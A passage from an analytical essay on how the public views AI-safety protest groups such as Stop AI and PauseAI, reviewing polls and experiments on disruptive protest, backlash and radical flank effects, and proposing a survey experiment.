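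YouGov's question about interrupting a political figure's speech is also an imperfect match for what AI protesters have done, which includes disrupting a conference and an industry dinner. People might be more or less tolerant of interrupting a company's guests, who are unelected and don't owe the public a hearing. YouGov didn't ask about hunger strikes, although they received some of the friendliest coverage of any AI protest.

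Democrats are more tolerant than Republicans of every disruptive tactic in the table, but even among Democrats no majority accepts interrupting speeches, blocking traffic or locking oneself to structures. Among people under 30, 26% find locking oneself to structures acceptable, compared with 6% of those aged 65 or over. Each subgroup contains only a few hundred people, so small differences between them mean little, but the 20-point age gap is far too large to dismiss.

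### Ordinary people or professional activists

People also judge a protest by who they think attends it. YouGov asked whether attendees at recent protests were mostly ordinary people or professional political activists. Overall, 56% said ordinary people and 24% said professional activists. Democrats chose ordinary people by 87% to 6%, while Republicans chose professional activists by 45% to 35%. When YouGov asked how often participants in American protests are paid, 43% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats answered "often".

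Hardly any of this suspicion can come from personal knowledge. Only 6% of all respondents said they knew someone who had been paid to protest, and almost nobody admitted to having taken money. Just 10% had attended a protest in the past year, so most people are relying on news reports, social media and what politicians tell them. Overall, 26% of Americans said the recent protests they had seen generally seemed violent (47% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats). Among people who had attended a protest in the past year, 8% said this of the ones they went to. The comparison doesn't prove that the coverage misled anyone, because people don't go to protests they expect to be violent and most of those who had gone were Democrats. But it fits what researchers have found about reporters' interest in disorder.

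In the spring of 2026 most respondents were probably thinking of demonstrations against Trump, which would explain much of the party divide. AI protests are not so obviously partisan. More than four in ten Trump voters want a pause, so AI protesters have a chance to reach Republicans who would dismiss most other marchers as paid agitators, but they could easily lose that chance. Tom Cotton's claim that Chinese money is behind the opposition to data centres appeals to people who already believe protesters are paid, and sharing a lobby with the Sunrise Movement, as QuitGPT did in August, makes an AI protest look like an ordinary left-wing one.

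### No poll on the groups themselves

No published poll seems to include a question that names Stop AI or PauseAI, or one about the hunger strikes or the attack on Altman's home. The share of Americans who approve of these groups, or have even heard of them, is therefore unknown.

The closest available poll is about Sam Altman. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults from 21 to 23 April, less than two weeks after the firebombing. Despite the news coverage, 31% weren't familiar with him, while 28% had an unfavourable opinion and 18% a favourable one. Far fewer people are likely to recognise a protest group with a handful of active members than the most famous executive in the industry.

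Disliking Altman also does not mean approving of an attack on him. YouGov found a similar distinction in views of Trump in late April, after a gunman opened fire on 25 April outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner, which Trump was attending. In that survey, 42% of respondents disagreed that Trump deserved sympathy for the incident and 40% agreed, but only 4% of the same respondents thought it appropriate to threaten violence against political opponents.

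The same survey shows that a pollster could have asked about the attack on Altman quickly and cheaply. A good poll would first ask whether people had heard of each group. It would then describe a particular protest neutrally, including awkward details such as the chain and the closed office. If it asked for opinions without checking whether people knew the groups, it would mostly measure reactions to their names, and "Stop AI" sounds much harsher than "PauseAI".

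### Why online applause is not a poll

Without a poll, some writers have used social media to gauge public opinion. Duffy found users of X who called the attack on Altman's home "justified", and one who called the attacker and Luigi Mangione "heroes". She fairly attributed these views to some corners of the internet. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, saw a generational divide in the reaction. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) went further. It treated Instagram comments that revelled in the violence as a sign of the public mood, and said that surveys "reinforced" this impression.

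The surveys showed that the public was far more pessimistic than experts about AI's effect on jobs and the economy, and that the share of young people who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%. They did not show that people were pleased about the firebombing of a house. The polls support the magazine's claim that many people dislike the industry. The comments are menacing but add no evidence for that claim.

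Comments are bad evidence of public opinion because nobody knows whom they represent. Most people who read about the attack wrote nothing, and those who did write may have been unusually angry, bored or fond of shocking people. One person can post many times, and some accounts belong to foreigners or bots. Platforms tend to promote posts that provoke a reaction, and reporters then pick the most striking ones to quote. A thousand comments cheering the attack would be compatible with almost any level of public support for it, including practically none.

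People also don't always mean what they post. The political scientist Ryan Kennedy (2025), in *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, points to the "online disinhibition effect", the tendency to say things anonymously online that one would never say or do in person. A user who calls a firebomber a hero may be venting about the price of electricity. Such comments can still do harm, since a disturbed reader can't tell who is joking either. Police can use them to help assess risk, but they are almost useless for measuring public opinion.

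A generational divide may still be real. In YouGov's protest survey, 12% of people under 30 said that threatening political figures with violence was always or usually acceptable, compared with 1% of those aged 65 or over. But the figure for people under 30 may be unreliable because YouGov recruits from a panel that people choose to join. When the Pew Research Center asked people in a survey of this type whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Pew has warned that such panels can be badly wrong about young adults, some of whom click through without reading.

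### How standard questions overstate support for violence

Some people answer polls on political violence carelessly. The usual question is also so vague that people can say yes to it while opposing every act of violence in the news.

In YouGov's late April survey, 13% of Americans said citizens are sometimes justified in resorting to violence to hold their government or politicians accountable. When the stated purpose was "to protect the country from radical extremists", 19% said physical violence could be justified, and 11% said the same of assassinating political officials. Only 4% thought it appropriate to threaten political opponents. More people accepted assassination than threats probably because the phrase "radical extremists" made them picture a national emergency, while "political opponents" made them picture an ordinary election.

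Kennedy studied what people have in mind when they answer poll questions. In September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, he asked 502 Americans two questions from a YouGov poll. One was whether citizens are ever justified in using violence to achieve political goals. An AI interviewer then asked each person what they had pictured and why they had answered as they did.

In the interviews, 73 people (14.5% of the sample) said violence could sometimes be justified, compared with 11% in YouGov's original poll. When the interviewer asked for examples, many of the 73 mentioned cases such as the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Only about 15, or 3% of everyone interviewed, were thinking of the United States today. Sixty-three of the 73 said violence must be a last resort, and just three said people could use it before exhausting other options. Nearly half were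 ambivalent about their answer.

Kennedy also asked whether it is acceptable to be happy about the death of a public figure one opposes. About 11% said it was, but more than a quarter of them volunteered that they opposed political violence, and many meant relief more than celebration. One person rejected murder, then added, "But that wasn't the question." Some of those who gloated over the attack on Altman's home may also oppose political violence.

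Kennedy calls these figures preliminary. The sample was small, and a language model sorted the interviews, although he also read them himself. People may have softened their views once an interviewer began to probe, though shame had not stopped them from giving the more alarming answer at first. Kennedy also cites Pew's estimate that between 4% and 7% of respondents in most online panels are "bogus". Such respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked. The 5% of Americans who told YouGov that threats of violence were acceptable fall within that range, so the real number may be much smaller.

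The people Kennedy interviewed mostly imagined violence as a last resort against a tyrant who had closed off every lawful remedy. That finding is less reassuring for AI, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone, and that no government will stop it, might think the same conditions apply. Nobody has asked the 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity whether they think so.

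## How disruptive protest changes support for a cause

YouGov's poll on protest tactics couldn't show whether a blockade changes anyone's mind about the cause. Researchers test this by giving randomly chosen groups of people different accounts of a protest and comparing their answers afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI protest, so the evidence comes from studies of other causes, mostly climate change.

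### The activist's dilemma

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the social psychologist Matthew Feinberg wondered whether disruption helps or hurts a movement after protesters blocked his path across the Berkeley campus and he struggled to sympathise with them, although he supported their cause. He, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested the question in six experiments, reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so the term covers blocking a road as well as vandalism and does not imply violence.

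*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, a 2017 working paper, describes an experiment in which participants read an article about an invented animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Some read that its members had marched peacefully. Others read an "extreme" or "highly extreme" version in which members broke the law, for example by breaking into an animal testing facility. Average support for the movement was 3.07 after the peaceful version, 2.60 after the extreme one and 2.62 after the highly extreme one, so both law-breaking versions lowered support by about 15%.

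Extreme protest reduced support for movements on the left and the right, even among people who sympathised with the protesters. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that conservatives who read about anti-abortion activists blocking the entrance to a clinic became less supportive of the movement. Liberals reacted the same way to demonstrators who blocked carloads of Trump supporters on their way to a rally. In *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020), Feinberg said that reading about extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump. The six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, and in five of them extreme protest also lowered support for the movement's central cause.

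The researchers attribute these losses to identification, the feeling of belonging to the same group as the protesters. They propose that people judge an extreme protest immoral, feel less emotional connection to the protesters, identify with them less and so support them less. In the animal rights experiment, identification was 2.70 among people who read about the march, 2.48 among those who read the next version of the article and 2.28 among those who read the last. But support did not fall between the last two versions, so identification can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also randomly assigned which article people read but not how they felt about the protesters, so the evidence for this chain of causes is weaker than the evidence that extreme protest lowers support.

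Activists face a dilemma because the tactics that put people off also attract reporters. They don't always recognise this. Of the 121 activists the researchers surveyed, 114 were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they expected these tactics to win popular support. The Stop AI organiser who wrote about the 2024 barricade was more realistic, since he hoped mainly for attention.

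The experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020* make every participant read about a protest. James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab, raises the good objection that in real life many more people hear about a blockade than about a march. Suppose that 1% of the country hears about a march and it wins over 2% of them. A blockade that reaches 30% of the country but wins over only 1% of them would gain 15 times as many supporters.

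However, publicity also multiplies losses. If the same blockade put off 1% of its audience, it would lose far more support than an unnoticed march could gain. The animal rights experiment cannot show whether disruptive protest gains or loses support overall, because it had no comparison group that read about no protest. The drop from 3.07 to 2.60 is compatible with the break-in being better than no protest at all.

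### Blame for the activists and not the cause

Many experiments compare protests that differ in several ways at once, such as their size, place and legality. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to vary only the obstruction. In June 2023 they showed 1,698 people in Germany a realistic but invented newspaper report about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first version, the activists demonstrated in a park beside the ministry. In the second, they blocked the adjacent street. In the third, they blocked the street and a driver used force against one of them.

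Participants rated the activists' actions from 1 to 11. The park demonstration scored 8.0, the blockade 5.9 and the blockade with the angry driver 5.6. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so the driver's aggression did not increase sympathy for the activists. Green voters, the activists' natural allies, rated the blockade lower when the driver intervened. Yet support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three groups.

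The participants were online volunteers, two-thirds of them men, and they leaned left. Joly and colleagues found much the same pattern among women, older people and voters on the right, which makes the skewed sample less worrying. A bigger problem is that Germans had already seen a lot of news about activists gluing themselves to roads. Of those who read about the park, 23% later said the activists had blocked a street. One more article may have been too little to change views people had formed over months.

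Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland also found that people held disruptive tactics against the activists but not against their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes their two experiments, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists spray-painted the property. Those who read about the blockade thought the activists more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. But in the British experiment, where the researchers asked more detailed questions, they were also more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it.

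Disruption may still reduce support for the specific policy that activists want. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes a study by political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt, who compared people who read about a disruptive protest with people who read nothing. One article was about a motorway blockade in Denmark and the other about an interrupted snooker match in Britain. Readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but their general concern about it did not change. Danes who read about the blockade, which was meant to stop new motorways, became more supportive of building them.

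A later British trial had more encouraging results. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary findings from 100 real news articles. She and a colleague drew the articles at random from two years of coverage, giving more weight to widely read ones, and compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%, and mentions of the environment as a top national problem rose by 13% from a baseline of 13%. (These are probably percentage points, since the trial could hardly have detected a smaller rise in policy support.) But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%, which suggests that some readers agreed with the activists but didn't want to be like them.

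Surveys taken during real campaigns are fairly consistent with this. Ozden's group polled the British public about Just Stop Oil's disruptive campaign of April 2022. More than 60% had heard of it, and support for the organisation fell across three surveys, but Ozden wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2022) that being disliked doesn't seem to affect support for a cause. Colin Davis, a psychologist at Bristol, reached the same conclusion from several studies and argued in *Just Stop Oil* that critics were wrong to think throwing soup on a painting would alienate people from the group's demand. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that the group had not turned the public against Britain's Net Zero policies. It had helped make new oil and gas licences a political issue, though it did little to widen awareness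 of climate change.

The climate evidence isn't unanimous. One preprint is titled *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*. Support for other causes may also be easier to damage. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests could worsen attitudes to animals themselves in the short term, although the group's other research suggested that the harm fades.

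Some of that other research followed people for six months after Animal Rising, a British group, delayed the Grand National horse race in April 2023. According to The Ecologist's *The impact of protest*, attitudes to animals improved whether or not people knew about the protest. So the finding suggests that the protest did no lasting damage, but it is poor evidence that the protest helped.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

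Critics of disruptive protest often cite a University of Pennsylvania poll, published as *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*. In October 2022, soon after activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, Patterson and Mann asked 1,031 Americans how actions such as stopping commuter traffic and damaging art affected their support for efforts to address climate change. Of those polled, 46% said their support fell, 13% said it rose and 40% said it stayed the same.

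The same survey contained an experiment that found no such effect. All respondents also answered a question about whether using fossil fuels endangers public health, half of them before the question about protests and half after it. If reminding people of the protests weakened belief in the problem, the second group should have been less likely to agree. They were very slightly less likely to, but the difference was not statistically significant.

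People are poor judges of what changed their opinions, because they can't observe what they would think if the protest had never happened. Someone annoyed by the soup protest may also report a fall in support just to express that annoyance. The poll's partisan figures suggest that many people did this, since 69% of Republicans reported a fall in support, but many of them probably had little support for climate action to lose.

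The experiment has weaknesses too. One sentence in a survey is a weak reminder of a protest that had been widely covered in the news, and believing that fossil fuels are harmful is not the same as supporting a policy against them. Patterson and Mann's survey therefore does not show that the protests were harmless, though it does show that 46% of people saying their support fell does not establish that it fell for all of them.

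The results of polls that ask people to judge protests directly also depend heavily on wording. An essay in TIME (2022) defended the Pennsylvania poll against a more favourable British survey, arguing that the British question implied that protests would protect the country's nature. That criticism is fair, but the Pennsylvania question mentioned traffic and damaged paintings, which did little to encourage a favourable response. A poll on AI protests could get either result, depending on whether it asked about "peaceful action to keep AI safe" or "chaining shut an office".

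### Race, police violence and votes

People can approve of a protest without thinking it will work, or disapprove of one they think will work. *By Any Means Necessary?* (Mclaren and Walker, 2024) tested this with Black and white Americans, who all read about the police killing of an unarmed Black man. For one group, the account included no protest. The other groups read about responses ranging from a simple march to setting fire to an empty police headquarters.

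Both Black and white participants judged the protesters more harshly as the disruption increased, and white participants generally reacted more strongly. But white participants who read about any protest, even a disruptive one, had more confidence that Black Lives Matter could bring about racial equality. A survey that asked only about approval would have missed this increase in confidence. A white reader might have been appalled by the fire and still concluded that politicians would have to respond. Black participants' view of the movement's effectiveness did not change.

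While the experiment measured reactions to a single article, Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines news coverage and elections during Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Newspapers wrote more about civil rights when protesters stayed nonviolent, especially when police or white vigilantes attacked them. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards riots and crime.

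Votes moved in the same directions. Wasow estimated that counties near nonviolent protests became 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more Democratic in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he compared places that were rainy in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, with drier ones, because rain kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to local politics. He concluded that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's election. This estimate assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only by preventing riots.

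Violence has not always had this effect. Mclaren and Walker cite research on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King. Living near the riots was associated with a shift towards liberal policies and the Democrats, apparently because the riots led more people, particularly African Americans, to take part in politics.

Wasow's findings seem to conflict with the Berlin experiment, in which aggression against the protesters made no difference. But Joly and colleagues could not ethically show their participants severe violence, and one invented driver's aggression is very different from police attacks with dogs and fire hoses shown on national television. The driver was also a victim of the blockade, while the police in Birmingham, Alabama, were defending segregation.

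AI protesters have had no comparable confrontation. Police outside OpenAI's office offered to let them protest on the sidewalk and then gave them citations. The nearest equivalent is Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail, which brought her more sympathetic coverage than her blockade had. Violence attributed to the protesters' side is a greater danger to them, since Wasow's work suggests it would shift attention from AI to public order.

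### One protest, several news reports

How the media report a protest can affect people's responses to it. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the rally presented as a matter of free speech were more willing to let the Klan hold such events than those who saw it presented as a threat to public order. In a similar experiment by Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber (1999), using reports on an anarchist protest in Minneapolis, viewers of the report most favourable to the authorities were more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police and less likely to identify with the protesters. Mclaren and Walker describe a more recent experiment by Brown and Mourão, in which coverage of civil rights protests that emphasised riots lowered support for the movement.

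The most useful experiment for understanding AI protest concerns Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, because hardly anyone knew the group's name at the time. In April 2019 its members blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, tested 1,441 people within 31 hours of the protest's start, excluding anyone who already knew much about the group. Participants saw a BBC report, a Daily Mail article, a video made by the activists or, as a control, a BBC item about Shakespeare's house.

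The activists' video increased support for the disruption by 0.6 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. The BBC report increased it slightly and the Mail article made no difference. Only the activists' video increased dissatisfaction with the government's record on climate change. None of the reports affected concern about the environment. The activists' video increased people's intention to take part in activism by only 0.1 standard deviations.

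According to the paper's summary for general readers, the Mail article decreased support for activism, but the detailed results show only a very small drop in people's intention to become active. The Mail's report was also fairly neutral. It was the only written report, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the newspaper's slant from the effect of reading rather than watching. Extinction Rebellion paid for the study and Kenward took part in the protests. The data and analysis are public, which makes that conflict of interest less serious.

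Over the same weeks, the researchers followed a nationally representative sample. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to about half. Environmental concern rose slightly, though a David Attenborough documentary and the school climate strikes may have contributed. Average support for the disruption did not change significantly, but opinions became more polarised, as one would expect if people got different accounts from different media.

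Real articles may differ less in their effects than these experiments suggest. In the British trial with 100 articles, how journalists reported a protest had few detectable effects. But only 26 people read each article, so the trial could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Patterson and Mann also found that it made no difference whether their question described activists as "damaging" art or "pretending to damage" it. People may ignore a single word when they already have a strong picture of the event.

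### What carries over to AI

Few people have a clear impression of Stop AI. In this respect it resembles Extinction Rebellion in its first days, or the fictional group Free the Vulnerable, more than Just Stop Oil. A single report could therefore form a reader's whole impression of the group, and how that report frames it probably matters more than framing did when Just Stop Oil protesters threw soup at paintings.

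The cause may also be at greater risk because few people know about it. Nylund thinks people can dislike climate activists and still care about the climate because they clearly distinguish the two. Someone who first encounters the idea of stopping AI when protesters chain a door has less basis for separating the idea from the protesters. The similar names of PauseAI and Stop AI make this worse, although a radical group can sometimes make a moderate one look more reasonable.

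Many Americans already want AI development slowed, so protesters don't have to persuade them from scratch. In a study by Dylan Bugden, cited by Joly and colleagues, civil disobedience increased support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that people cause climate change. Other research suggests that the public forgives disruption more readily when it thinks the authorities have neglected a problem. Both findings are encouraging for AI protesters, but opinions about AI are newer than opinions about climate change or abortion, and probably easier to move in either direction.

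More attention might not help as much as activists expect. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. The experiment was about AI as a political issue rather than protest, but it gives a reason to doubt that more publicity automatically leads to a bigger movement.

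There is only weak evidence that Stop AI gains support by targeting AI companies, even though Americans distrust those companies' leaders. In Nylund's experiments, people judged a blockade of a fossil fuel company's headquarters no more favourably than one at a shopping centre or department store. He suggests that they saw the company's employees as ordinary people, much like the shoppers. A study covered by PsyPost suggested that the effect of civil disobedience depends on whether the public finds the tactic and target appropriate, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

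Not delaying bystanders is probably a bigger advantage. Joly and colleagues argue that motorists in a traffic jam look like hostages, which makes it hard for viewers to remember that the demands are aimed at the government. Nobody was stuck outside OpenAI's office, which was closed on a Saturday, but that wouldn't make the blockade popular. Conservatives disliked the blockade of an abortion clinic even though it also targeted an organisation they opposed.

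The target also affects how much coverage a protest gets. Researchers call the connection between what protesters do and what they want "action logic". The connection is clear when protesters chain an AI company's door, but not when they throw soup at a painting to stop oil drilling. Commons Library's *Making a Scene and Making Sense* reports that Just Stop Oil and Animal Rising got the most coverage from protests that were very disruptive and had little apparent logic. These protests also brought in more donations, and each extra protest in a week was associated with about 20 more donations. Stop AI may therefore be giving up some publicity by choosing a target clearly connected to its cause.

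Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, think the debate pays too much attention to the public, and that it matters more whether a tactic disrupts powerful decision makers. By that standard, the Saturday blockade was a poor choice, because blocking an empty office avoided disrupting OpenAI as well as bystanders.

The experiments suggest that a blockade like Kaufmyn's would make readers think worse of Stop AI but leave their general wish to slow AI down roughly unchanged. Its effect on support for a permanent ban is the least certain. The Danish motorway result is a bad sign for Stop AI, because a ban, like a halt to new motorways, is a specific policy that people associate with the protesters.

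### An experiment on the "extremist" and "principled" frames

Researchers could test these predictions by showing participants different versions of a report based on the February 2025 blockade. Every version would state the group's demand in one sentence and give the same facts, including the chain, the closed office, the police offer to let the group protest on the sidewalk, and the citations. The report would use an invented name for the group so that participants' memories of Sam Kirchner or the attack on Sam Altman's home didn't influence their answers. The researchers would tell participants afterwards that the name was invented.

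A simple comparison of a hostile article with a friendly one would have a flaw. Friendly articles usually explain why the protesters are afraid, so readers might respond to the argument and not to the description of the people. The activists' video in Kenward and Brick's experiment had this problem. The remedy is to vary the label and the reasons separately:

| Condition | Event in the report | Label for the protesters | Explanation of the extinction risk |
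|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; a report on AI companies' plans | None | No |
| 2 | Legal rally on the sidewalk | None | No |
| 3 | Blockade | None | No |
| 4 | Blockade | "Extremist" | No |
| 5 | Blockade | "Extremist" | Yes |
| 6 | Blockade | "Principled" | No |
| 7 | Blockade | "Principled" | Yes |

Comparing conditions 2 and 3 would show the effect of obstruction, as in Berlin. Comparing conditions 1 and 3 would show whether the blockade was better or worse than no protest, which the animal rights experiment could not show. The last four conditions would test the labels. The article should apply "extremist" only to the group's tactics and never mention violence. The researchers could then ask participants whether they believed the group was violent, to find out whether readers move from one meaning of "extremist" to another.

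Participants would first name the country's most important problems in their own words, before any question about AI could prompt them to mention it. They would then rate the blockade, the group and how much they identified with the group. To measure support for the cause, the researchers could use *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which has separate questions on slowing AI development and on banning AI that is smarter than humans. The two must be scored separately, because a blockade could reduce support for the ban alone. Participants' responses to Reimer's (2025) list of 25 controversial protest actions would show whether the article changed what they accept from protesters in general.

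Saying that you support a cause takes little effort, so each participant should also get a small bonus and the chance to give some of it to a group campaigning for a pause. The researchers would wait until the end to ask participants whether the protest had changed their support. They could then compare these answers with the actual differences in support between conditions to learn how far to trust polls like the Pennsylvania one.

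With 700 people in each condition, or 4,900 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two conditions. Pooling the two versions of each label would lower the detectable difference to about 0.11. Extinction Rebellion's video had an effect several times larger on support for disruption, but the experiment could still miss an effect as small as the video's effect on activism intentions. A second survey two weeks later would show whether any backlash had faded, as it seems to have after disruptive animal rights protests.

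The design would still force people to read about the protest, which was Ozden's objection. To address this, the researchers could show a separate sample of people a page of headlines, including one about either the rally or the blockade, and let them choose what to read. If three times as many people opened the blockade story as the rally story, the researchers would give its effect on each reader three times the weight when estimating the effect on the public.

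## How a radical group affects support for moderate ones

A blockade can change what people think of groups that took no part in it. Someone who reads that Stop AI chained OpenAI's door might decide that PauseAI is sensible by comparison, or that everyone who protests against AI is dangerous. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines named this kind of influence the radical flank effect.

### Contrast and association

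People tend to judge things against whatever they have just seen, so a moderate group can look milder beside a radical one, which makes it easier to identify with and support. This effect is called contrast. The opposite effect is association, in which dislike of the radical group spreads to the moderate one and the whole movement starts to look dangerous.

Haines found signs of a contrast effect in the finances of seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, donations multiplied in the early 1960s, when activists were taking radical action such as the Freedom Rides. Most of the new money came from wealthy white donors, and moderate groups such as the NAACP got more of it than radical ones. But donors also saw television footage of police attacking peaceful marchers,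 and they might have given to the NAACP for that reason alone.

Other research on real events suggests that moderate groups can lose support when people associate them with radical ones. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm et al., 2024) cites a study in which an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and another in which a Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage.

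Studies like these have trouble separating cause from effect. A group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention, which would make the radicals look responsible for the moderates' success. Or the most desperate members of a failing campaign may turn to sabotage, which would make them seem to have caused the failure.

Researchers expect a radical group to make moderates look more reasonable by contrast when the public can easily tell the groups apart, particularly if the moderates openly reject the radicals' tactics. They expect it to hurt moderates by association when opponents or reporters persuade people that the groups are the same. Many also think violence makes this harm more likely.

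### Experiments with invented groups

Two of the researchers behind the activist's dilemma experiments also tested the radical flank effect, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). In the first experiment, 1,116 people, recruited online in equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, read about an animal rights group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and the entrances to meat companies' offices, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence.

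Everyone then read the same description of another group, which held peaceful demonstrations. Average support for this group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about mild ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other group was radical and 69.3 when it was peaceful. People were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events (53.1 against 48.9). As contrast predicts, they rated its tactics as less radical, although the description of those tactics did not change.

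Radical demands made much less difference than radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the demands had no significant effect on opinions of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify more with the moderate group but did not increase support for it. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

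The moderates gained least when the other group had both radical demands and radical tactics, as Stop AI does. Radical tactics raised support for the peaceful group by 0.05 points among people who read about the demand to end all use of animals, and by 0.42 points among those who read about the milder demand. The climate results lean the same way, with a gain of 2.6 points out of 100 for the more radical demand and 5.1 for the milder one. Neither difference is statistically significant, so both may be due to chance.

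As the researchers acknowledge, the design also encouraged participants to contrast the two groups by presenting them one after the other. If participants had read about the groups a week apart, they might have remembered only that some climate activists throw stones. Since everyone read about two groups, the experiments show that moderates do better beside a radical group than beside another moderate one, but not whether they would do better still with no other group around.

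Dasch and colleagues ran similar experiments before those results came out. In Britain, 485 people read an invented news article about two student groups protesting because their university had cut back on sustainable catering. One group, PlanetVeg, was peaceful. The other, SuperGreens, was also peaceful in one version, but in another its members harassed people who wouldn't sign a petition and injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 out of 7 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful.

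An American experiment with 455 people came closer to the situation of Stop AI and PauseAI. Participants read about a campaign against fracking that had split over tactics into two groups. Green Uintah was peaceful, while Stop Fracking, in some versions, rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Support for Green Uintah was slightly higher when it was contrasted with a violent Stop Fracking (3.83 against 3.56), but the researchers could not rule out chance. The presence of a peaceful group clearly reduced support for the violent Stop Fracking, which was 1.91, compared with 2.70 beside an equally violent group.

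Dasch and colleagues expected these effects mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause, since opponents of a movement are unlikely to join it whatever its tactics. They measured sympathy by agreement with statements about threats to the environment. Sympathetic people's support for Green Uintah was about half a point higher when the group appeared alongside violent radicals, while resistant people's support did not change. The difference between the two audiences was not statistically significant (p = 0.107), so it remains a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study to test. If it holds, it would be good news for moderates who want to recruit supporters.

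Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, did not reproduce the large gain in the British experiment. He showed the PlanetVeg articles to 127 Americans and found practically no effect. His sample was small and less conservative than the original one. His result still makes a gain as large as the British one unlikely among people like his participants, but it doesn't rule out the smaller gains that Simpson and colleagues found.

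| Experiment | People compared | Gain for the moderate group, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 | No |
| Kane, catering | 127 | 0.03 | No |

The average gain in support for the moderate group, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. This is small, but none of the five experiments found that radicals reduced support.

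### Violence and distance

In experiments, moderates gained support even when the radicals were violent. The climate radicals in Simpson and colleagues' work threw stones at people's cars, and SuperGreens hurt a security guard. These results don't fit Waging Nonviolence's 2022 report that only nonviolent radicals had been shown to help moderates.

The riot in Barcelona may have had the opposite effect because the public could not easily tell who was responsible. Participants in an experiment read that one named group was violent and another was not, while people watching a riot on television just see a crowd. If this explanation is right, violence harms moderates most when people can't tell the groups apart, and the experiments understate the danger because they tell participants which group was violent.

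*They're going too far*, a preprint, describes an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* recommends that radical and moderate groups emphasise the messages they share. A moderate group can do both by agreeing with the radicals about the problem while condemning their actions.

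*Do Words Matter* (2026) found that people's opinions of climate activism were associated with both the activists' tactics and how the media framed it. If an article calls both a radical group and a moderate one extremists, readers have little reason to see a contrast between them.

### Friends of the Earth and the motorway blockade

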